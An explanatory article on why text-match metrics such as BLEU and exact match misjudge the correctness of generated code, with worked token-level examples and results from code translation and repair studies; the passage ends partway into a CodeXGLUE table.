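# Why BLEU and other text-match metrics misjudge whether generated code is correct

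## How exact match and BLEU score a program

Text-match metrics score a machine-generated program by comparing it with one that a person wrote for the same task, without running either. Exact match and BLEU are the simplest of these metrics, and CodeBLEU is a later extension of BLEU. Since the mid-2010s, researchers who train models to write code have used such scores to decide which model is better. A programmer would instead run the program on a few inputs and check the output. Because the metrics don't involve running the program, their scores can disagree badly with the results of that check.

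A code generation model takes a description and writes a program, called the candidate. Evtikhiev and Sokolov (2022), in *Out of the BLEU*, call the description an intent and the output a snippet that implements it. A code generation dataset pairs each description with one human-written program, the reference solution. In the Hearthstone dataset, which Ling, Blunsom and colleagues (2016) used in *Latent Predictor Networks for Code Generation*, the descriptions are 665 cards from a trading-card game and the reference solutions are the Python classes that implement those cards in a game simulator. Another early dataset, Django, consists of single lines of code from a web framework, each with an English description.

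A candidate can be close to the reference solution in two senses. It can resemble it, with the same words and symbols in the same order. Or it can behave like it, returning the same output for every input. Take the task "return the sum of the even numbers", with this reference solution:

```
return sum(x for x in nums if x % 2 == 0)
```

The line keeps every number that leaves no remainder when divided by two, and adds those numbers up. Now change one character:

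```
return sum(x for x in nums if x % 2 == 1)
```

This candidate adds up the odd numbers. A different programmer might have solved the task with Python's built-in `filter` function:

```
return sum(filter(lambda n: n % 2 == 0, nums))
```

For the list 1, 2, 3, 4, the reference solution and the `filter` candidate both return 6, but the candidate ending in `== 1` returns 4. The wrong program looks almost exactly like the reference, even though the correct one looks rather different.

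### Why the scores came from machine translation

Early neural work on code generation treated it as translation from English into Python or Java. *Neural Machine Translation for Code Generation* (KC and Morrison, 2023) describes the framework the two tasks share. A model receives one sequence of tokens and produces another, and it learns by raising the probability of each next token in the human-written target, which is a sentence in translation and source code in code generation. Ling and colleagues used two ordinary statistical translation systems as baselines on their card games. Researchers also adopted their evaluation metric from translation.

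Text-match metrics also had practical advantages. Human assessment is the gold standard, as Evtikhiev and Sokolov note, but having programmers grade every new version of a model would be too slow and expensive. A text-match score requires only the reference solutions already in the dataset, not tests or a safe environment for running unknown code.

Ling and colleagues considered running the programs, as researchers who generate database queries do to check whether a query returns the right answer. They left this for future work because some of their cards have conditional effects (draw a card if the player has none) and others have random ones (put a random card in the player's hand), so one run is not enough to establish whether the code is correct. In *CodeBLEU*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020) objected instead that running programs depends on the programming language, its compiler and the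 available computing power, so the method does not transfer easily between tasks.

Once a few papers had reported these scores, later papers needed them for comparison. *Abstract Syntax Networks for Code Generation and Semantic Parsing* (Rabinovich, Stern and Klein, 2017) gave this reason for reporting exact match and BLEU on the Hearthstone cards. In 2020, Ren and colleagues described overlap scores such as BLEU as the most popular way to evaluate generated code. Evtikhiev and Sokolov list thirteen code-generation systems and studies from 2016 to 2022, of which ten used BLEU, eight used exact match, and four ran the code in some form.

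Benchmarks have since shifted toward testing the generated code. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes pass@k, which counts how often a model's programs pass a set of tests, as the de facto standard for code-generation benchmarks. Text-match scores are still in use. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) lists BLEU and exact match alongside pass@k as common metrics for generation tasks. *EyeMulator* (2025), which trains code models to imitate where human readers look, includes exact match in its main results for code completion and Java-to-C# translation.

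### Exact match

Exact match is the share of candidates that are identical to their reference solutions, token for token. If a model writes 200 programs and 30 of them reproduce the reference, its exact match is 15%. Papers use several names for this metric. Ren and colleagues call it "perfect accuracy", and *A Syntactic Neural Model for General-Purpose Code Generation* (Yin and Neubig, 2017) calls it "accuracy", which a reader can easily mistake for the share of programs that work.

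Exact match is useful for indicating how many outputs a person could use without editing them, which is why Ling and colleagues chose it. Their system scored 4.5% on Hearthstone, or three of the 66 cards in the test set.

Some researchers loosen the definition of exact match. *EyeMulator* ignores whitespace differences and also counts a match when either the candidate or the reference contains all of the other, since a model often writes surrounding code along with the requested part. This version still compares text, so a correct program fails to match if one variable is renamed throughout.

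To estimate how often exact match rejects a correct program, Yin and Neubig read a random sample of candidates that had failed it, 100 from Django and 50 from Hearthstone. Around 2% were equivalent to the reference, for instance because the model had used another parameter name or had written out a default value that the reference omitted. On Django, where their system had an exact match of 71.6%, correcting for this would add a little over half a percentage point. They concluded that the metric was reasonable but not ideal, and wrote that a direct measure of functional equivalence would be more interesting.

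The result is probably right for 2017, but it depends as much on the models as on the metric. All the Hearthstone failures in the sample were programs that implemented only part of the card. A strict metric rarely rejects correct programs when most of the programs that fail to match are wrong. A model that usually solves the task in its own style would have many more correct programs among its mismatches, and the 2% figure can't be used to estimate how many.

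Exact match also has nothing to offer on the even-numbers task. Both candidates differ from the reference, so both score zero.

### BLEU, step by step

Exact match scores of zero were common in the early experiments. Ling and colleagues tried five baseline systems on Hearthstone, and all five scored 0.0. They therefore added BLEU to show the "degree of closeness" to the correct code, and the same systems' BLEU scores ranged from 28.5 to 62.5.

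Kishore Papineni, Salim Roukos, Todd Ward and Wei-Jing Zhu published BLEU (bilingual evaluation understudy) in 2002 as an automatic substitute for people who grade translations. BLEU first splits the candidate and the reference into tokens. These are mostly words in a sentence, but in a program they are names, keywords, numbers, operators and brackets, so `sum(x` becomes the three tokens `sum`, `(` and `x`.

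BLEU next compares n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. A candidate of 15 tokens contains 15 single tokens, 14 runs of two, 13 runs of three and 12 runs of four. For each length from one to four, BLEU calculates the n-gram precision (p₁ to p₄), which is the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Single tokens show whether the candidate uses the same vocabulary as the reference, and longer runs show whether the tokens are in the same order.

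A plain count of matches would be easy to cheat. The BLEU paper gives the example of a "translation" that consists of the word "the" seven times. Since "the" occurs in the reference "the cat is on the mat", all seven words would match, for a perfect precision of 7/7. BLEU therefore clips the count, crediting an n-gram at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. The reference has "the" twice, so the precision drops to 2/7. In programs, clipping mostly affects brackets, commas and variable names that recur.

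The four precisions are then combined with a geometric mean, that is, the fourth root of their product. 

One low precision pulls a geometric mean down more than it would an ordinary average, and a single zero makes the score zero. Lee, Li and colleagues warn users about this in *Source code for nltk.translate.bleu_score*, the widely used BLEU module of the Python library NLTK. Their example is a sentence that shares words with its references but no run of three or four, so BLEU gives it 0. They offer several "smoothing" methods that replace the zero count with a small number. One of these raises the sentence's score to 3.7.

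Precision alone would favour very short candidates, since a model could write only the few tokens it is sure of. BLEU corrects for this with a brevity penalty. With c for the length of the candidate and r for the length of the reference, the penalty BP is 1 when c is at least r, and e^(1 − r/c) when the candidate is shorter. On a scale of 0 to 100, the full formula is:

BLEU = 100 × BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

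The original BLEU method scores a whole test set, or corpus, at once. It divides the total number of matching n-grams in all candidates by the total number of n-grams in them. It adds up their lengths too, so long outputs weigh more than short ones. Papers on code often compute BLEU for each candidate and average the results instead, as Yin and Neubig did. In a two-sentence example, Lee and colleagues get 59.2 by pooling the counts and 62.2 by averaging the scores. That three-point gap is large in a literature where, as Evtikhiev and Sokolov point out, papers have claimed progress on a rise from 29 to 30.

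A single score for a whole test set can hide large differences between models. Evtikhiev and Sokolov imagine one model whose candidates all score 50 and are hardly relevant to the task, and another that scores 100 on half the tasks and zero on the rest. Their corpus scores are close, but a programmer would much prefer the second model because it gets half the tasks right.

### What the validation of BLEU covered

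BLEU became accepted in machine translation because the paper that introduced it found that its scores correlated highly with human judges' ratings. This supports the claim that, over a large enough body of text, people tend to prefer translations from the system with the higher BLEU score. It gives much less support to the score of any single sentence.

The difference matters because BLEU often scores individual sentences unfairly. A translator who writes "big" where the reference has "large" loses points for a good translation. Across a corpus, these losses can affect all the competing systems about equally, so their ranking can still be correct. BLEU also accepts several references per sentence, which helps because a match with any of them counts, but code datasets usually supply only one. If the even-numbers task had a second reference solution written with `filter`, the correct candidate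 would score 100.

Even in translation, BLEU scores do not always correlate with human judgement. In *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006) accepted that the correlation had held in many cases, but they gave counterexamples and warned that workshops were comparing systems by BLEU without checking the rankings by hand.

Researchers adopted BLEU for code generation before anyone had validated it for that use, and Evtikhiev and Sokolov still found no validation as late as 2022. The translation result cannot be assumed to carry over to code. A reader can often follow a sentence with two phrases swapped, but the same swap in a program will often make it invalid. More fundamentally, BLEU measures a program's wording, while the user cares about what the program does. Unlucky mismatches probably don't even out across tasks either,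 because a model whose usual style differs from that of the reference solutions will lose points on task after task. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) still accepts metrics like BLEU as a rough first measure of generated code, but notes that they cannot assess functionality or logical correctness.

### The even-numbers task, worked through

The reference solution has 15 tokens:

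`return` `sum` `(` `x` `for` `x` `in` `nums` `if` `x` `%` `2` `==` `0` `)`

The wrong candidate has the same 15 tokens except for the fourteenth, which is `1` instead of `0`. The correct candidate has 17:

`return` `sum` `(` `filter` `(` `lambda` `n` `:` `n` `%` `2` `==` `0` `,` `nums` `)` `)`

| | Wrong candidate (`== 1`) | Correct candidate (`filter`) |
|---|---|---|
| Single tokens that match (p₁) | 14/15 | 9/17 |
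| Runs of two (p₂) | 12/14 | 5/16 |
| Runs of three (p₃) | 11/13 | 3/15 |
| Runs of four (p₄) | 10/12 | 1/14 |
| Product of the four | 0.5641 | 0.00236 |
| Brevity penalty | 1 | 1 |
| BLEU | 86.7 | 22.0 |
| Exact match | no | no |
| Result for 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 6 |

In the wrong candidate, only the `1` fails to match, so 14 of the 15 single tokens match. Because the `1` is the second-to-last token, it appears in exactly two runs of each longer length, and all the other runs match. That gives 12 of 14 two-token runs, 11 of 13 three-token runs and 10 of 12 four-token runs. The product of the four fractions is 0.5641, and its fourth root is 0.867.

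The correct candidate matches the reference on nine single tokens: `return`, `sum`, `(`, `%`, `2`, `==`, `0`, `nums` and `)`. The candidate has two opening and two closing brackets, but the reference has only one of each, so clipping limits the credit to one of each. Five two-token runs match: `return sum`, `sum (`, `% 2`, `2 ==` and `== 0`. Three three-token runs match: `return sum (`, `% 2 ==` and `2 == 0`. The only four-token match is `% 2 == 0`. The candidate is longer than the reference, so it incurs no brevity penalty. The product of the four precisions is 0.00236, and its fourth root gives a BLEU score of 0.220.

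That single run of four is all that keeps the correct program above zero. Suppose the programmer had tested for even numbers with `not n % 2`, which is also correct:

```
return sum(filter(lambda n: not n % 2, nums))
```

No run of four tokens now matches, so BLEU is 0. The smoothing method that adds 0.1 to a count of zero raises it to 8.3.

The choice of tokens has a similar effect. If the evaluator splits the lines only at spaces, `0)` in the reference and `0,` in the `filter` candidate become different tokens. The `filter` candidate then drops from 22.0 to 0, while the wrong candidate rises from 86.7 to 90.4. Translation researchers have the same problem, and *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* mentions SacreBLEU, a variant that aims to standardise the tokens.

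The example shows two errors. The first is that a correct program can score low because its author reached the same result in a different way. The `filter` candidate loses points for `lambda`, for the name `n` and for an extra pair of brackets, none of which affects the answer. Ling and colleagues acknowledged this problem as early as 2016. One of their cards lets a player draw several cards, and they noted that a programmer could also have written it as a loop that draws until both players hold the same number of cards.

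BLEU can also give a wrong program a high score because the program copies most of the reference. The fragment `return sum(x for x in nums` has no condition and no closing bracket, and Python cannot run it. All its n-grams occur in the reference, so only the brevity penalty lowers its score. It scores 41.7, nearly twice as much as the correct candidate.

The results of Ling and colleagues already showed the same error. For each new Hearthstone card, one of their baselines found the training card with the most similar description and returned that card's program unchanged. It reproduced none of the 66 reference solutions, yet its BLEU of 62.5 was the highest of the five baselines and only 3.1 points below the paper's proposed system. On Django, the same method got 14.7% of the lines exactly right and had a BLEU of 18.6. Hearthstone classes share most of their structure, so a program for the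 wrong card already contains much of the text of the right one.

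## Why correct programs receive low scores

Almost every task leaves the programmer as much choice as the even-numbers task does. The description specifies what the program must return, and the programmer chooses the names, the order of the steps, the library functions and the method. Any program that returns the right output for every input is correct, and the reference solution is only one such program.

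A programming task has unlimited correct answers, because a programmer can always add a variable or a pair of brackets without changing the result. Most of the variation is ordinary. *On the Differences Between Correct Student Solutions* (Luxton-Reilly, Denny and colleagues, 2013) examines Java exercises from programming courses, including one that asked students to return the sum of two integers. Some students wrote `return a + b;`, some wrote `return (a + b);`, and others first stored the sum in a variable called `result`, `sum` or `c`. If `return a + b;` is the reference, the extra brackets in `return (a + b);` leave no matching run of four tokens, so BLEU is 0.

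In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the OpenAI paper that introduced the Codex model, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) argued that text-match metrics cannot account for the "large and complex space" of programs that are equivalent to the reference. They considered this a more fundamental problem than any detail of the BLEU formula. The same objection appears in *CODE-DITING* (2025), which lists the penalty for correct but different implementations among the faults of metrics that need a reference.

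*On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness* (2024) describes exact match as a lower limit because a candidate identical to the reference also gets the highest value on every other reference-based metric. If the reference is correct, its copies are too, so the share of candidates that work is at least the share that match exactly. The share that work can be far higher, depending on how many other ways there are to solve the task.

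### One harmless change at a time

The effect of each kind of difference is easiest to see on a small program. Take the task "return the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n", with this reference solution:

```
total = 0
i = 1
while i <= n:
    total += i
    i += 1
return total
```

The reference has 19 tokens, not counting line breaks and indentation. The seven candidates below all return the same result as the reference for every whole number n from 0 upwards, yet all score zero on exact match. The last column gives BLEU after an evaluator renames the variables in both programs to `v0` and `v1`, in order of appearance, but keeps the input name `n`.

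| Change to the reference | BLEU | BLEU with standard names |
|---|---|---|
| `total` becomes `result` | 73.3 | 100 |
| `total` becomes `s`, and `i` becomes `k` | 0 | 100 |
| The first two lines change places | 80.7 | 0 |
| A `for i in range(1, n + 1)` loop replaces the `while` loop | 21.2 | 21.2 |
| `return sum([i for i in range(1, n + 1)])` | 0 | 0 |
| `return sum(range(1, n + 1))` | 0 | 0 |
| `return n * (n + 1) // 2` | 0 | 0 |

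Renaming a variable affects more than the changed tokens, because every run of tokens that contains the new name also stops matching. Changing `total` to `result` affects three of the 19 tokens but six of the 16 four-token runs. When both variables are renamed, 12 single tokens still match but no four-token run does, so BLEU falls to 0. Smoothing that replaces the zero count with 0.1 raises the score to 12.8.

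Reordering independent statements is the mildest change. The first two lines don't depend on each other, so they can go in either order. All 19 tokens still match, and only the runs of tokens that cross the end of a moved line stop matching.

The choice of loop matters more. A `for` loop advances `i` automatically, so the lines `i = 1` and `i += 1` disappear, and `range` adds brackets and a comma that the reference doesn't have. A list comprehension, which writes the loop inside a single expression, shares no two consecutive tokens with the reference, and neither does code that passes the range directly to Python's built-in `sum` function.

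The last candidate uses a different algorithm. It calculates the answer from a formula, without a loop, so it takes about the same time for a million numbers as for ten. Many programmers would prefer it to the reference, but its BLEU score is 0.

Scores of exactly zero occur partly because the program is short. Renaming a variable in a hundred-token function usually leaves many four-token runs intact, and one program without a match doesn't reduce a pooled corpus score to zero. The correct program still loses points in both cases.

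### Renaming variables to a standard form

An obvious remedy is to remove naming differences before comparing the programs, as teachers do when they have to sort thousands of student solutions. *OverCode* (Glassman, Scott and colleagues, 2015) describes an earlier system by Rivers and Koedinger that replaces students' variable names with arbitrary symbols, so `daysInMonth` might become `v0`.

In the table, standard names make both renamed candidates identical to the reference, but they lower the reordered candidate's BLEU score from 80.7 to 0. The first variable in that candidate is `i`, so it becomes `v0`, the name that `total` has in the reference. The two names are therefore swapped throughout the program.

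OverCode, built by Glassman and colleagues, avoids this problem by running each solution on test inputs and giving the same name to variables that take the same sequence of values. For n = 3, `total` goes through 0, 1, 3 and 6 while `i` goes through 1, 2, 3 and 4, whichever line comes first. OverCode then groups solutions that contain the same set of lines, in any order. This would recover the first three candidates in the table.

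OverCode's method would not work well as a metric, however. It ignores the order of lines, which does no harm in OverCode because the solutions it handles have already passed the course's tests. But an untested candidate could have `return total` above the loop instead of below it, and it would then have the same lines as a correct program but return 0. The method also requires running the code on test inputs, and an evaluator who can do that can check the output instead.

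Renaming doesn't help with the other four candidates, since their differences aren't in the names. Further rewriting rules could turn some `for` loops into `while` loops, but they could never cover every pair of equivalent programs. *In-IDE Code Generation from Natural Language* (2021) points out that program equivalence is undecidable in general, so no procedure can correctly decide whether any two programs are equivalent. A perfect standard form would provide such a procedure, because two programs would be equivalent exactly when their standard forms matched. CodeBLEU compares the programs' grammatical structure and the flow of values between variables, but *CodeBERTScore* (2023) notes that valid programs may differ in these too.

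### Collecting several references

The other obvious remedy is to write several reference solutions for each task. How much this helps depends on how much correct programs vary, which Luxton-Reilly and colleagues measured for ten short Java exercises. They grouped the correct student solutions by control flow (the arrangement of branches and loops), ignoring names, spacing and the statements between branches. Identical programs always fall into the same group, so a reference can exactly match at most as many solutions as its group contains.

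For an exercise on reversing an array, 132 correct solutions had only six structures. Five reference solutions, one for each of the most common structures, would cover the structure of 131 of them. Luxton-Reilly and colleagues counted 58 structures among 179 correct solutions to an exercise on weekly pay, in which the hourly rate rose with the worker's age between 20 and 40 and overtime paid double. The five most common structures covered only 62 of those solutions, or 35%.

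The instructor solved the pay exercise in two lines, using `min` and `max` to limit the age bonus, where a student might write a chain of `if` statements. Only five students' solutions had the instructor's structure, making it the 17th most common. If a dataset used the instructor's program as its only reference, at most five of the 179 correct solutions could match it exactly, and only if they also had the same names and brackets.

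Across all ten exercises, the five most common structures in each exercise covered 1,058 of 1,622 correct solutions, or 65%. Five references per exercise could therefore exactly match at most 65% of these solutions. This percentage may not apply to models, because beginners' solutions may well vary more than those of a model that has learned common habits from public code.

Extra references help BLEU more than exact match, because partial matches also raise a BLEU score. But they also give wrong programs more text to match, and they cover only the methods their writers thought of. For example, adding a reference that uses `n * (n + 1) // 2` would give a full score to a candidate with the same code, but a candidate that uses `(n * n + n) // 2` would still fail exact match.

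### Translated functions that passed their tests

Translation between programming languages should suit text-match metrics better than most tasks. The model receives a complete program, so it doesn't have to choose an algorithm and can keep the original names and statement order. *Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages* (Lachaux, Roziere and colleagues, 2020) tested this with TransCoder, a model that translates functions between C++, Java and Python.

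TransCoder learned from public GitHub code, without any pairs of matching programs. It was trained first to fill in hidden tokens and next to restore corrupted functions. It then translated functions into another language and learned to recover the originals from those translations.

Lachaux and colleagues evaluated code translation on functions from GeeksforGeeks, a website that publishes solutions to the same coding problems in several languages. The versions of each function return the same output and use a similar algorithm. The researchers ran each translated function and its reference on ten random inputs, and counted the translation as correct only if all ten outputs matched. They called the share of correct translations computational accuracy.

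| Translation | Exact match (%) | Passed all tests (%) | Passes per exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++ to Java | 3.1 | 60.9 | 19.6 |
| C++ to Python | 6.7 | 44.5 | 6.6 |
| Java to C++ | 24.7 | 80.9 | 3.3 |
| Java to Python | 3.7 | 35.0 | 9.5 |
| Python to C++ | 4.9 | 32.2 | 6.6 |
| Python to Java | 0.8 | 24.7 | 30.9 |

From C++ to Java, about 20 translations passed for every one that matched the reference. The lowest ratio, from Java to C++, was still more than three to one. Because the ratio varied nearly tenfold across translation directions, exact match also ranks them incorrectly. It puts C++ to Java below Python to C++, although almost twice as many C++ to Java translations passed.

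Ten random inputs can miss an error, so some of the passing translations were probably wrong. For example, one function Lachaux and colleagues tested checks whether a number written as text is divisible by 13, and a program that always returned "false" could pass on random letters. They therefore drew some strings from digits alone, and they checked by hand any test script whose output was the same for all ten inputs. Even if one in ten of the passing C++ to Java translations were wrong, 55% of all the translations would still be correct, while only 3.1% matched the reference exactly.

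Naming probably explains part of the gap. In one correct translation from C++ to Java, TransCoder changed `max_len` to `maxLen` and `ending_index` to `endingIndex`, following the usual Java style. The new names would not match a reference that kept the C++ names.

A later comparison fits this explanation. Liu, Li and Zhang (2023), in *Syntax and Domain Aware Model for Unsupervised Program Translation*, retrained TransCoder on a much smaller collection of Java and Python functions, with no C++. From C++ to Java, the retrained model's exact match was 11.0%, compared with 3.1% for the original. But with five translations per function, it passed the tests on only 49% of the functions, compared with about 70% for the original, so the weaker model had the higher exact match. A model that has seen less Java may copy more of the C++ names, which would help it match the reference without making its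 programs work, but Liu and colleagues did not test that explanation.

The researchers' own system, SDA-Trans, also trails further in BLEU than in tests. Translating from Java to C++, it had a BLEU score of 83.4, compared with 97.0 for the original TransCoder, but their test results were only about two points apart, at 84.7% and 86.9%.

In *Summarize and Generate to Back-translate*, Ahmad, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022) trained PLBART to translate between Java and Python and compared it with TransCoder on the same test functions. They counted how many of the translations that passed the tests also matched the reference.

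| Translation | Model | Functions tested | Passed | Matched the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java to Python | PLBART | 464 | 188 | 24 |
| Java to Python | TransCoder | 464 | 218 | 17 |
| Python to Java | PLBART | 482 | 154 | 2 |
| Python to Java | TransCoder | 482 | 157 | 6 |

PLBART produced 188 passing translations from Java to Python, but 164 of them (87%) differed from the reference, and exact match would count those 164 as failures. Exact match would also rank PLBART above TransCoder for Java to Python, although TransCoder passed on 30 more functions.

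The count of 24 is somewhat uncertain. Ahmad and colleagues report an exact match of 2.8% for PLBART in their main results, but 24 of 464 is 5.2%. The lower figure may cover a larger set, since Liu and colleagues count 868 test functions, only a little over half of which have unit tests. If 2.8% applied to the 464 functions, only 13 of the 188 passing translations would be exact matches, and an even larger share of correct translations would fail exact match.

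### When exact match is a fair test

Exact match works well when the task leaves almost no choice in how to write the answer. Suppose the loop in the sum program began with `while i < n:`, which stops one number too early. The natural repair is to change `<` to `<=`. The existing program already determines the names, the order and the algorithm, so most correct repairs will be identical. A few will differ, such as `while i < n + 1:`, which also works.

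In a similar task, researchers remove one line from a working program, and the model has to restore it from the code before and after. In *SDSAT* (2024), the two versions of the CodeLlama model restored between 73% and 85% of such lines exactly, depending on the model's size and the programming language. These rates are far higher than those for translating whole functions, partly because the task is easier. If 80% of the lines match, exact match can wrongly reject at most 20% of the answers.

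Longer gaps can be filled in more ways, and researchers often add tests for them. *Meet in the Middle* (2023) reports exact match for single lines alongside pass@k. *DreamOn* (2026) uses exact match for one benchmark of missing code and test results for another. In code completion, *From Guessing to Placeholding* (2026) trains models to leave a placeholder where they are unsure, and it adds test runs to its text-match scores to examine the completions that don't match. For one model, the training raised the share of completions that passed from 58% to 83% for single lines and from 37% to 60% for several lines.

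An evaluator can check whether a task is narrow enough for exact match by running a sample of each new model's programs that don't match the reference. If nearly all of them fail, exact match is a reasonable substitute for testing.

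## Why wrong programs receive high scores

Exact match rarely accepts a wrong program, because a copy of a correct reference is also correct. BLEU gives credit for partial matches, so a wrong program can still receive a high score. It may differ from the reference in one token that changes the result, or have the right pieces in the wrong order. It may also share the reference's routine code and differ only in the main logic.

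### A single wrong token

Take again the program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to n:

```
total = 0
i = 1
while i <= n:
    total += i
    i += 1
return total
```

For n = 3 it returns 6. Each row of the table changes one of its 19 tokens.

| Change to the reference | BLEU | Result for n = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| `return total` becomes `return i` | 94.3 | 4 |
| `total = 0` becomes `total = 1` | 86.6 | 7 |
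| `i <= n` becomes `i < n` | 84.9 | 3 |
| `total += i` becomes `total -= i` | 84.9 | −6 |

All four wrong programs score higher than the best of the seven correct rewrites in the previous section, which scored 80.7. Returning `i` instead of `total` discards the whole calculation but lowers the score the least, because the last token of a program belongs to only one run of tokens of each length.

A token in the middle belongs to two runs of two, three runs of three and four runs of four. If a program has N tokens and one of those in the middle is wrong, the precisions are:

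p₁ = (N − 1)/N, p₂ = (N − 3)/(N − 1), p₃ = (N − 5)/(N − 2), p₄ = (N − 7)/(N − 3)

Most of the terms cancel, leaving a product of (N − 5)(N − 7) / (N(N − 2)). Its fourth root gives a BLEU of 85.8 for a program of 20 tokens, 94.8 for 50, 97.4 for 100 and 98.7 for 200. The same bug lowers the score less in a longer function because the number of broken runs stays the same while the total number of runs grows.

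Programmers often make mistakes that change only a token or two. *A Controlled Experiment of Different Code Representations for Learning-Based Program Repair* (Namavar, Nashid and Mesbah, 2021) studies swapped arguments, wrong operators and wrong operands, which are among the most common bugs that involve names. Its example comes from Angular.js, a JavaScript framework. The function `setTimeout` expects another function and then a delay, but a programmer had written `setTimeout(delay, fn)`. Every individual token still matches, and in a function of 100 tokens the mistake would leave a BLEU of about 96. Scored on its own, the line would get 0, because no run of three tokens matches the correct version.

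Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2024), in *What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?*, tested whether BLEU and other scores can tell harmful edits from harmless ones. They made variants of short Python programs from a collection of programming tasks. Some variants keep the program's behaviour, such as by renaming a variable or turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. Others change it, usually with one small edit, so that `+` becomes `-`, `and` becomes `or`, or `True` becomes `False`. They also paired each program with five unrelated ones. The test set had 4,415 pairs, of which 1,860 were equivalent.

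They used average precision, which sorts the pairs from highest to lowest score. At each equivalent pair, it calculates the percentage of pairs so far that are equivalent, then averages these percentages. BLEU reached 48.5, compared with about 42 for a random order and 100 for an order that puts every equivalent pair before every non-equivalent one.

Even that small lead over chance probably comes from the unrelated programs, which are easy to recognise. With five for each of the 341 test programs, they would make up 1,705 of the 2,555 non-equivalent pairs. If BLEU ranked all of these last but ranked every small harmful edit above every equivalent program, its average precision would be 47.0, only slightly below the actual result. However, Maveli and colleagues designed the pairs to be difficult, with equivalent programs that differ in wording as much as possible, so their result doesn't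 measure how often a model makes such mistakes.

### The right pieces in the wrong order

BLEU checks the order of tokens only within runs of up to four, regardless of where in the program a run occurs. If `i += 1` moves above `total += i` in the sum program, the loop adds 2, 3 and 4 instead of 1, 2 and 3, so the result is 9, not 6. All 19 tokens still match, and the BLEU score is 72.1.

Reordering a program's lines lowers its score only where it breaks matching runs of tokens that cross from one line to the next. Callison-Burch and colleagues made this argument about translation in 2006. They marked every place in a machine translation where two neighbouring words did not occur together in any reference. Cutting the translation at those places and shuffling the pieces does not reduce the number of matching runs. A translation with k tokens and b matching pairs of neighbouring tokens falls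 into k − b pieces, which have (k − b)! possible orders. Their example had 18 tokens and ten matching pairs, so there were at least 8!, or 40,320, versions with a similar score.

The same can happen in code. Suppose two parts of a program share a list called `items`, and a lock prevents them from changing it at the same time. Each part must acquire the lock before it changes the list and release it afterwards. The task is to remove the first item, and this is the reference:

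```
lock.acquire()
del items[0]
lock.release()
```

One candidate removes the item with `pop`, which works just as well:

```
lock.acquire()
items.pop(0)
lock.release()
```

Another has the same three lines, but the first and last have changed places:

```
lock.release()
items.pop(0)
lock.acquire()
```

Both candidates have a BLEU of 47.9. The second one releases the lock before acquiring it. If no part of the program holds the lock at that moment, Python stops with an error on the first line. If another part holds it, the candidate changes the list while that part is still using it, which the lock was meant to prevent. Each candidate has 16 tokens and eight matching pairs, so the formula again gives 40,320 orders, nearly all of which are invalid Python.

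In *Does BLEU Score Work for Code Migration?*, Tran et al. (2019) took a system that translates Java methods into C# and shuffled the pieces of its translations in a way that kept the average BLEU the same. An experienced developer graded 375 translations from each version against C# code that programmers had written. On a scale from 0 (useless) to 1 (works as it is), the original translations averaged 0.88 and the shuffled ones 0.62.

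The experiment is a fair test of the metric because two systems with the same BLEU differed greatly in quality. No real system shuffles its output like this, though, and one shuffled method had its own name near the end. Tran and colleagues also found a misplaced token in the unshuffled output of another translation system, which had put an opening brace in the middle of a list of arguments. The method could not compile, but its BLEU was 67.3.

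Callison-Burch and colleagues pointed out that there are fewer ways to reorder a candidate the closer it is to the reference. The even-numbers candidate that ends in `== 1` has 15 tokens and 12 matching pairs, so it divides into three pieces that can be arranged in only six orders. For near-copies of the reference, a single wrong token is therefore a more serious problem than reordering.

Replacing one unmatched token with another also leaves the score unchanged. The even-numbers candidate would still have a BLEU score of 86.7 if it ended in `== 7`, although it would then return 0 for every list of whole numbers. Callison-Burch and colleagues remarked that two unmatched words in their translation could just as well have been "black" and "helicopters".

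Translation researchers have also produced nonsense by aiming for a high score. *12 Critical Flaws of BLEU*, a review of 37 studies, describes an experiment by Smith and colleagues (2016) with a system that used the reference translation to raise its BLEU score. One of its sentences began "the democratic system in this sense , the measures partially undermine", and it scored higher than an ordinary machine translation of the same text.

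### Routine code and copied code

Many of the tokens in a program are routine. Loop headers, declarations and brackets recur from one program to the next, and programmers call such code boilerplate. In C or Java, this line adds up the n numbers in the array `a`:

```
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) { sum += a[i]; }
```

The next line sets all of them to zero:

```
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) { a[i] = 0; }
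```

The second line has a BLEU of 76.7 as a candidate for the first task, even though it erases the data. The two lines share the first 15 of their 23 tokens. A shorter kind of Java loop, `for (int x : a) { sum += x; }`, calculates the sum correctly but scores only 14.8.

BLEU gives every token the same weight, so a closing brace counts as much as the operator that decides the result. Tran and colleagues noticed that translated methods could have a moderate or high BLEU score while lacking important function calls or variable names. These methods consisted mostly of keywords and separators, such as `if`, `public` and brackets.

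Some datasets contain far more boilerplate than others. In the Hearthstone dataset, according to Evtikhiev and colleagues, every class inherits from one of three parent classes and almost every class has exactly two methods. *David vs. Goliath* (2025) notes that the most frequent n-grams can inflate the similarity between unrelated programs. CrystalBLEU, a later variant of BLEU, excludes these n-grams for this reason.

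A candidate can also earn points by copying from the task description. One task in CoNaLa, a dataset of Python questions from the website Stack Overflow, is to concatenate the strings in the list `['a', 'b', 'c']`. The right answer is `abc`. A baseline model offered this instead:

```
set(['a','b','b'])
```

A set is an unordered collection without duplicates, so the code doesn't join the strings, and it doesn't have the right letters either. Evtikhiev and colleagues report a BLEU score of 48.09 for it and 100 for another model's answer, which joined the strings correctly. The wrong answer shares six consecutive tokens with the reference, from the opening bracket to the comma after `'b'`, and most of these come from the list in the question.

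Copying the input raises text-match scores most when the task is to revise existing code, because most of the input should stay as it is. *CodeXGLUE* (2021), a collection of benchmarks for code models, includes a repair task with Java functions from GitHub. The model receives a function as it was before a bug fix, and the reference is the function after the fix. The paper compares three trained models with a "naive" method that returns the buggy function unchanged.

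| Method | BLEU, up to 50 tokens | Exact match (%), up to 50 tokens | BLEU, 51 to 100 tokens | Exact match (%), 51 to 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
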